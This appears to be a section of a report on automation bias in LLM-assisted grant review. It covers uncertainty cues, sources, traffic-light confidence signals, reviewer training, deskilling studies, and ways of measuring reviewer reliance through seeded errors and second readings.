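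Courts have been much less forgiving of professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations invented by ChatGPT. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer who had done the same to pay costs and audit all her files. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases of hallucinated material in legal proceedings worldwide. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts have treated invented citations as professionals' failure to verify rather than as an excusable error by a tool.

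A disclaimer can protect the developer while leaving the professional more exposed, because it shows that someone told her to check. A warning on the screen would also make it easier for the funder to shift blame onto its reviewer, the danger Green sees in oversight rules.

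## Warnings tied to a particular answer

A warning that appears beside only some recommendations can show the reviewer which ones to spend her time on, which a general disclaimer can't do. Its value depends on how much more often it appears beside wrong recommendations than right ones.

Suppose the funder's model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and its software puts a red mark on 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones. The mark has a likelihood ratio of 6, and 40% of the marked recommendations are wrong. A mark is too weak to justify an override, but it is a good reason to open the application. Fewer than 5% of the unmarked recommendations are wrong, so the reviewer could reasonably spend less time on them, although they include 40 of the 100 errors.

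### Doubt expressed in words

The simplest warning is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer. A model may write one unprompted, or software can add one when the model's estimated confidence is low. The reader then has to check the answer elsewhere.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. In two of these groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other, with phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

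| Group | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Doubt expressed in the first person significantly improved overall accuracy, but the smaller gain from impersonal doubt could have been due to chance. Participants who saw the first-person version were more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4%). Those who saw the impersonal version more often blamed the question or conflicting information. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system.

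The improvement is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so wrong answers were no more likely to include a doubtful phrase than right ones. The phrases probably helped by sending people to other sources, where they could find out which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. A grant reviewer could check an answer in the same way if she has the application open, but not if she has only the summary.

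First-person doubt may also have made people more careful about answers that expressed no doubt. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw doubt. The group that saw impersonal doubt showed no such difference. These figures come from separate exploratory analyses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

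Expressing doubt at random would do harm with a more accurate model. When the AI was right, impersonal doubt lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when the AI was wrong, it raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. The result was a net gain in the experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would fall by about nine percentage points on the answers that expressed doubt. The funder should therefore add phrases of doubt only if its past cases show that they appear mainly on wrong answers.

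### Explanations and sources

LLMs usually explain their answers without being asked, and many products add links to sources. An explanation could expose a mistake by laying out the reasoning, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

To separate these effects, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers asked participants not to do their own searches.

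| What came with the answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants followed answers without explanations or sources more often when those answers were wrong, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Adding sources slightly increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

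Sources gave this protection even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to open them, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Discouragingly, people who opened a source still usually answered wrongly in these cases, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

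Sources can mislead a reader who never opens them. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though they followed the AI less often. One participant in the 2024 experiment assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. The sources in these experiments were good, and fabricated or irrelevant ones could do more harm.

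The reviewer is more likely to check a source if checking is easy. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. They tended to prefer excerpts from a source, which showed them the part that supported the answer. One said she would probably not check a link if she was in a hurry. For the arsenic-sensor application, a quoted sentence with a page number should therefore be more useful than a list of three articles at the bottom of the summary.

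People made the fewest mistakes on wrong AI answers when they were given sources without an explanation. But Kim and colleagues warn that leaving out the explanation could lower overall accuracy when the AI is much better than its users. Their results suggest that, if people behaved the same way, the explanation would be worth including once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both.

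This calculation may not apply to a specialist who can judge an application without the AI's explanation. It also leaves out a third option, which is to show evidence on both sides without defending an answer, as the funder's evidence prompt does.

### Contradictions the reader can see

Sometimes a wrong answer contains evidence of the error. One of Theta's answers stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who divided the first figure by the second would get about half.

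These contradictions arose on their own when the researchers asked ChatGPT to justify wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted most of the answers that their own explanations disproved.

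Software could look for contradictions and highlight them, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In a grant summary, it might highlight a sensor priced at $40 in one paragraph and $400 in another. The reviewer would then look up the price in the application, since at most one figure can be right.

A summary without contradictions is only slightly more likely to be right. If the funder found contradictions in a quarter of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones, 75 of its 100 wrong recommendations would have no contradictions. Finding no contradiction would lower the probability of an error only from 10% to about 8%. The real rates could be quite different, because these come from just 24 explanations.

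Asking the model to explain further doesn't seem to be a good substitute for checking. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts such as requests for a step-by-step explanation. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 attempts, but their confidence rose in 19.

### Highlighted passages

Highlighting can direct the reviewer to one doubtful phrase in a long summary. The usual method marks words the model gave a low probability. But a word can have a low probability because several other words would have done equally well. A model might split its probability between "inexpensive" and "cheap" but give a high probability to a false number of prototypes, so the reviewer would check the adjective and miss the number.

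This may partly explain why highlighting did not help people tell good advice from bad in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Other studies have had better results. Kim and colleagues cite research by Spatharioti and colleagues on AI search answers as support for highlighting uncertain parts, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished faster when software highlighted the code they were likely to edit. That method predicts what a person will need to change, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know than the probability of a word.

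The funder could instead have the software highlight every sentence in the summary for which it finds no supporting passage in the application. This would catch the forty prototypes if the application never mentions them, but like the quotation filter described earlier, it could miss a misreading of a genuine passage. Too much highlighting would also defeat the purpose, because if half the summary is highlighted, the reviewer has to read nearly all of it with the same care.

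### What a confidence figure means to the reader

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than a phrase or a highlight. In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took "85% confidence" as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during one interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

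The last of these misunderstandings is probably the most dangerous for a review protocol, because the reviewer would skip the check the funder employs her to do. A better label would be "Of past recommendations with this rating, about 85 in 100 were right", if the funder has the records to support it. The earlier findings on overconfident models are a good reason not to print the model's own figure uncorrected.

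Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a right or wrong answer. The conversation had a confidence label or percentage, source icons, icons combined with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator. People rated the answer's accuracy and the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right.

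The indicators had small effects on these first impressions, and the effects disappeared once people learned the truth. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions of a single conversation, so it can't show whether an indicator would improve a reviewer's decisions over a round of 400 applications.

For a funder, the effects on first impressions may matter more than the fact that those effects fade, because its reviewer gets little feedback on her rejections. If a misleading "85%" gives her the wrong impression, she may never get the feedback to correct it.

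False confidence can also damage trust in later answers. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. They reacted much more strongly to the idea of high confidence in a wrong answer, and one said he would probably stop using AI. A reviewer can't usually stop using the funder's system, but she might start ignoring its confidence figures, including the accurate ones.

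### Descriptions of where the model tends to err

The funder can also describe the kinds of application where its model makes mistakes. To do this, it tests the model on applications that have already been decided, groups the errors and looks for patterns. The description might be, "The model often misreads budgets in foreign currencies."

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applications have such budgets, and the model is wrong on 15 of them. For these applications, the odds of an error rise from 1:9 to 3:7 before the reviewer looks at anything else, so she needs less evidence to override. The description also lets her go straight to the exchange rate, whereas a red light might make her reread the whole application.

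She has to remember the description and recognise when it applies, which gets harder as the list grows. The software could show the note only on applications with foreign budgets, but it would still cover only 15 of the model's 100 errors, and a reviewer who concentrates on listed weaknesses may overlook the other 85. The description also goes out of date when the funder changes its model or prompt. If the new model reads foreign currencies well but often misses attachments, she would follow the old note to the wrong page.

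### A traffic light for doctors

The most relevant test of a case-by-case warning on professionals is a randomised trial from Pakistan. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested a combination of two cues on 72 physicians trained to use LLMs. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

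The control group saw the recommendations in ordinary text. When the other group opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top, which the researchers intended to make expectations more realistic. Below it, they saw a percentage and a red, orange or green light for that particular recommendation.

The trial's registration, copied on the website ClinicalTrials.Veeva, sets out how the light works:

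1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings, so that one badly calibrated model has less influence.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90% and give an orange light. A green light requires a rating of 100% from every model, and the usual safety warning stays on the screen even then.

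Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the participants were doctors making a judgment, and better reasoning matters more than a lower opinion of AI. But the interval is wide, and the true gain could be too small to matter much in practice.

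The overall gain doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught. If the cues helped only on the three flawed recommendations, a gain of 7.6 points over six equally weighted cases would mean a catch rate about 15 points higher on those three. If the cues also made physicians more willing to accept good advice, the catch rate would have risen less, and part of the overall gain would come from a lower false-override rate.

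The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician in the treatment group received both. The accuracy notice could have produced the whole gain by making physicians generally more careful, or the light could have produced it alone. The notice might even have done harm by encouraging too much trust, since ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was presumably well above 50%, but only half of the recommendations in the trial were sound.

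Separating the effects of the notice and the light would take four groups of physicians, who would see neither cue, only the notice, only the light, or both. This design would still need care because the benchmark accuracy also determines when the light turns red. If the benchmark were 75% instead of 85%, the recommendation with an average rating of 80% would get an orange light. UCSF lists a trial with separate research questions about two AI features for clinicians assessing chest pain or breathlessness. One feature updates the AI's probabilities as evidence comes in, and the other adds a 95% confidence interval.

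### When the models share a mistake

The traffic light depends on at least one of the three models rating a wrong recommendation as doubtful. This was probably easier in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong answer could also lead it to rate that answer as likely to be correct.

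The other two models can share the mistake. They may have learned the same outdated medical advice, or all three may lack the same fact. If the water office has refused the arsenic-sensor team access to its wells and the application doesn't mention this, all three models could give "fund" 100%. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of one odd rating, but it can't supply the missing fact.

The resulting green light could be worse than no light. Suppose the funder's reviewer normally catches 40 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations. With the light, she catches 60% of the wrong recommendations marked red or orange, but only 10% of those marked green, because she hardly reads the green applications.

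| Wrong recommendations with a green light | Caught on green | Caught on red or orange | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The light helps her catch 10 more errors than before if the models share only a few mistakes, but she catches five fewer than before if they share half. These rates are invented, and the table leaves out any good recommendations she rejects because of a red light, but the funder could measure all of these with past cases. It should use errors its model really made, because the other models may notice planted ones more easily.

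The funder can reduce the risk by excluding the model that wrote the recommendation from the ratings. It can also give one rater different evidence, such as a database of current permits, so that the raters don't all rely on the same application. The safety warning beside a green light probably won't be enough, because general disclaimers did little to change people's decisions in earlier experiments.

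### Choosing between a targeted signal and a general notice

Researchers have seldom compared general warnings directly with warnings tied to a particular answer. Bo and colleagues did, and a disclaimer worked better than highlighting in their experiment, but the difference may have been chance, and highlighting improbable words is a weak form of targeting. Qazi's trial combined a general notice with a targeted light, so it can't show which kind works better either.

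The main argument for targeting warnings is that even a moderately accurate signal helps the reviewer choose which applications to read closely. But Kim's random expressions of doubt reduced over-reliance without indicating which answers were wrong. Some of the benefit of a targeted signal may therefore come from interrupting the reviewer, which a general notice might also do until she gets used to it.

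A general notice at least takes little work to add, and it doesn't mark any wrong answer as safe. A targeted signal takes more work to build, and the funder has to keep checking whether it still matches the model's errors. For a small funder with few decided cases, the most sensible signals are probably those the reviewer can verify herself, such as an unsupported sentence, a contradiction or a missing permit. She can usually identify a false alarm by opening the application.

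A funder with better records could add a light to show overall confidence. At first, the light should probably use only red and orange, with everything else left unmarked. The reviewer might still relax when she sees no colour, but a green light would give her an official reason to relax.

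## Training reviewers and testing whether they still catch errors

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' traffic-light trial had taken a course on LLMs before they saw the coloured lights. The team had good reason to add something to the course, because doctors with similar training in an earlier trial had followed a good deal of bad advice.

### Trained doctors with flawed advice

The earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a GPT-4o recommendation alongside their usual resources.

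Half of the physicians received recommendations without deliberate errors. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues put errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor could have spotted them, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration.

Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

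The trial can't show whether training works, because its plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives both groups the training. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. If untrained physicians lost 25 points with flawed advice and trained ones lost 14, the training would have prevented a loss of 11 points.

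The same gap weakens a more positive result from the team. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that trained physicians scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one, and presents this as evidence of a critical need for AI education. But both groups had taken the course, so the difference measures the benefit of the LLM.

### Courses on prompts and on the limits of AI

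In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared trained and untrained AI users. They asked 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The consultants received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance. One group had no AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

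| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes |

The gap in accuracy between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (*p* was between 0.08 and 0.10), but the trained consultants spent significantly less time on the task. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, so a manager who judged the consultants by their prose would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often.

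The training slightly improved the quality of work on a separate set of product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. So the materials, which were lessons in prompting, seem to have taught people to get more out of the model where it was already useful. A funder that buys a prompting course should not assume it has trained its reviewers to find errors.

A lecture on AI's limitations may not be enough either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave one to 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started their hospital placements. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those whose first answers were weak, and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They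 seemed to know that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. Every student heard the lecture, so its effect can't be isolated. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a teacher-led discussion.

No trial seems to have compared reviewers who practised on cases in which the AI was known to be wrong with reviewers who didn't. The nearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, used such cases to measure how much wrong suggestions affect reviewers' accuracy. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who did best, gave the right rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion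 was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%.

### A course for the funder's reviewers

With so little direct evidence, the funder has to build a course from indirect findings and common sense, and test its reviewers before and after they take it.

The course could begin with mistakes that the funder's own model has made on grant applications, since a general talk on hallucination would mostly repeat the disclaimer. In a pilot at NYU Langone, a New York health system, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who checked the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the conclusion that users need to know both that AI makes errors and which types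 it makes. For the funder, these might include an invented result, a budget in the wrong currency, an overlooked sentence on page 14, and a genuine quotation about another team's work. The trainer would show each error beside the page that exposes it.

Reviewers would then practise on old applications for which a panel has settled the right decision. *The Real Risk*, teaching advice from Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine, suggests exercises in which students find AI errors and explain what is wrong. The explanations are useful because a reviewer can reject a bad recommendation for a bad reason and be right only by luck.

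If 10% of the practice recommendations were wrong, as in real work, a set of 30 would contain only three errors. The trainer could raise this to ten, but reviewers might then learn to override too readily. With ten errors in the set, evidence justifies an override if it is more than twice as likely to appear when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. In real work, it has to be more than nine times as likely. The trainer should therefore tell reviewers that errors are more common in the practice set, and finish with a longer set with errors at the normal rate.

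The order of the cases probably matters too. A run of correct recommendations at the start, like the one Dratsch and colleagues used, builds trust that the later ones may not deserve. A run of errors at the start could make people rely on the system too little afterwards. Wang and Baiocchi cite two studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes had this effect. Putting the cases in random order avoids both problems.

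After each practice case, the reviewer would see the right decision and the page that settles it, whether or not she overrode the recommendation. She needs to hear about the good recommendations she rejected as much as the bad ones she accepted. Practice may be the only time she quickly finds out whether a rejection was right. In the experiments Berger and colleagues re-examined, people tended to work better with AI when they received feedback.

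A manager should also tell reviewers that they are free to disagree with the model, and behave accordingly. If the director has praised the model to the whole staff, a new reviewer may hesitate to contradict it. She will hesitate more if she is called to a meeting about her first override after hearing nothing about her first 50 confirmations.

The funder should repeat the practice before each round and after any change to the model or the prompt, using new errors each time. Otherwise, a reviewer who remembers the application with the forty prototypes will catch that error from memory, without checking the application.

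### Skill after months with the machine

A reviewer who starts out skilled may lose the ability to judge a 40-page application without the model's half-page summary if she reads that summary every day.

The best-known evidence for such *deskilling* comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI in some procedures. They studied 1,443 of these colonoscopies, done by 19 doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the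 fall. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, and the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so other changes in those centres at the same time may have contributed to the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

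A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than adenoma detection. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The first and last rates did not differ significantly. Experienced doctors barely changed, with 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal.

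Even so, the Norwegian result does not rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about five points. Three of the six found fewer polyps afterwards and three found more. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had gained another year or so of practice, which could have hidden a decline.

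The two studies may also both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who uses AI in the morning may search less carefully without it in the afternoon, but recover the habit of careful searching after giving up AI for good. If so, the funder's reviewer is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because the reviewer will keep using the model indefinitely.

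Grant review is very different from examining colonoscopy video, and neither study involved an LLM, but they do show that results depend heavily on when the measurement is made. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effects that a study could measure, and an invented example illustrates the differences. Suppose that after six months, a funder compares four groups of reviewers on similar applications.

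| Experience with the model | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| See it now for the first time | 88% |
| Have used it throughout | 85% |
| Have used it throughout, but decide this case without it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* of the model is 8 points (88 minus 80). The *habituation effect*, which comes from getting used to the model, is −3 points (85 minus 88). Their sum is the *global effect*, a net gain of 5 points from introducing the model. The *skilling effect*, which would reveal deskilling, is −4 points (76 minus 80).

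Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people have the tool throughout, some go without it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Hiding the recommendation on a random selection of each reviewer's cases might be less trouble, but a funder that did this would compare 85% with 76% and credit the model with a gain of 9 points, when 4 of those points come from the decline in its reviewers' own judgment.

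That takes more reviewers than most funders have. A small funder can still have each reviewer decide a few applications per round without the model and track the results for several years, ideally pooling them with those of other funders. It would take that long because an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one requires about 800 decisions before and 800 after.

### What an override rate hides

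Most organisations will track a simpler measure, such as how often reviewers override the model. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 80.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Good overrides | 75 | 10 |
| Bad overrides | 5 | 70 |
| Errors left | 30 | 160 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 0.6% | 7.8% |

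The first reviewer removes most of the model's errors, while the funder would be better off without the second. A dashboard of override rates would show 8% for both. If a manager thought that was too low and asked for 10%, each reviewer would probably make more of the same kind of overrides as before.

Where reviewers write down their own view before they see the recommendation, the funder can also measure how they respond to the model. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for this in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right:

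RAIR = cases in which she changes to the right answer ÷ all cases in which she started wrong and the AI was right.

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong:

RSR = cases in which she keeps the right answer ÷ all cases in which she started right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The clinicians in the nephrology trial described earlier had a RAIR of 0.48 (85 of 178) and an RSR of 0.99 (68 of 69). They already resisted almost all the bad advice, so they would have learned little from a course on the dangers of hallucination, and it might have made them worse at accepting good advice.

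The ratios can distinguish reviewers who look the same on a cruder measure. *Switch fraction*, one of several measures listed in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the earlier example of alerts, the model was right in 135 of the 220 disagreements and the reviewer in 85. Suppose two reviewers each switch 98 times.

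| | Good switches | Bad switches | RAIR | RSR | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 81 | 17 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 149 |
| Second reviewer | 60 | 38 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 107 |

Both have a switch fraction of 45%. Only the first reviewer does better than the model would have done alone.

Neither ratio includes cases in which the reviewer and the model start with the same wrong answer. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an older approach calls such a case appropriate reliance if the person ends up right, while Schemmer's scheme has no category for it. Since shared mistakes are the hardest to find, the funder should count total errors alongside the ratios. It should not replace any of these measures with a trust questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, treats trust,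 reliance and appropriate reliance as different things that need different measures.

### Seeded errors and second readings

All these measures require cases with known answers. The funder can supply some by seeding errors, roughly as follows:

1. Someone outside the review team picks applications that a panel has already decided and on which the model really did make a mistake.
2. The software places them among the reviewer's ordinary cases, with the original wrong recommendation.
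3. She handles them like any others.
4. The software records her decision and stops it from reaching an applicant.

Suppose she catches 18 of 30 seeded errors. Her catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. That range includes the 45% break-even rate from the earlier example, so her score doesn't prove that her review is worth having. The funder would need about 90 seeded errors to narrow the range to 10 points either side, and could spread them over several rounds.

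The false-override rate is easier to neglect than the catch rate, and it matters more. Suppose the funder also gives her 100 recommendations known to be right, and she overrides five. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. At 2%, she needs to catch only about a fifth of the errors to break even. At 11%, she would have to catch practically all of them. Because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, a small mistake in this rate can change the answer more than a large mistake in the catch rate. A test containing only seeded errors can't measure false overrides, so a reviewer who overrides everything would get the highest score.

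Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. An invented test with a silly name is easy to spot, and a mistake so obscure that only its author could find it is unfair. A *blind second review* avoids this problem by checking for errors that nobody planted. Another reviewer decides a sample of the same applications from the original files, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles any differences.

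The sample should include confirmations, because they contain the errors the reviewer missed, but rereading overrides finds more mistakes per hour. The reviewer in the earlier example made 40 good overrides and 45 bad ones, and confirmed 60 wrong recommendations among 915. A second reading would find about seven errors in 100 of her confirmations and about 21 in 40 of her overrides. At half an hour each, the 140 readings would take 70 hours, so the funder may prefer to do them once a year. If the reviewer catches most of the seeded errors but the second readings keep finding real ones she missed, the seeded errors are too easy to spot.

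### Time and behaviour on screen

The time a reviewer spends on each case is very easy to record. If she confirms a 40-page application in 50 seconds, she hasn't read it, even if she gives reasons for her decision. The funder can infer much less from a long time, because she may have spent it on the wrong page or on the phone. Time is most useful for choosing which decisions to read again.

Other behavioural traces may also help reveal over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how 77 people, mostly students, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. They ranked survival equipment for situations such as being stranded on the moon, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of it reached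 the participants' final work. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses, and software sorted these into recurring patterns.

People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to skip careful reading at the start, paste whole sections, return repeatedly to its answers, and move around the page in large jumps. Those who relied on it less read the task first, checked the answer, then worked more independently and edited what they had pasted. Some people hesitated over a false answer, asked a follow-up question, and then accepted the answer anyway, which is a good reason not to count a reviewer's questions to the model as checks.

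For the funder, the equivalent signs would be a reviewer who never opens the application, or whose written reasons repeat the summary word for word. Liu and colleagues hope that software could detect such behaviour as it happens and intervene only then, perhaps by asking the reviewer to open the relevant page. But they found correlations in a session of about an hour and a half, with people who had no professional stake in the result. An expert who goes straight to the budget may also look like someone who is skipping the rest. These signs could justify a second reading or a conversation, but hardly a warning letter, and such weak evidence would hardly justify logging every keystroke.

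### Objections to covert tests and speed targets

A reviewer may reasonably dislike being tested without her knowledge. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had volunteered for a study that an ethics board had approved, and their jobs did not depend on their scores. An employee has less choice. If she discovers the tests by accident, she may stop trusting her managers and start looking for seeded cases when she should be reading real ones. Seeded cases also delay decisions for real applicants.

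The funder can tell reviewers that seeded cases will appear throughout the year, roughly how many to expect and who will see the results, without revealing which cases they are. This is better than announcing each test in advance, which would show only how reviewers behave on test days. Reviewers who know about the seeding may read every case more carefully, which would distort a research trial but benefits the funder as long as the seeding continues.

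A score of 18 out of 30 is too imprecise for ranking staff, since a colleague who caught 14 might be just as good. The missed errors can show a reviewer what to practise next, especially if they are of one kind. If several reviewers miss the same errors, the fault is probably in the summary, the prompt or the time allowed, and the funder should not blame the reviewers. The funder should consider removing someone from review only after repeated poor results, confirmed by second readings that she has had a chance to answer.

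Speed targets can undo the benefits of training and testing. Suppose that confirming a recommendation takes ten minutes and overriding one takes 40, because the reviewer has to find the relevant page and write out her reasons. On 400 applications, a reviewer who confirms every recommendation finishes in about 67 hours, while one who overrides 8% of them needs about 83. The first reviewer exactly meets a target of six applications an hour and the second misses it, so the target encourages reviewers to agree with the machine.

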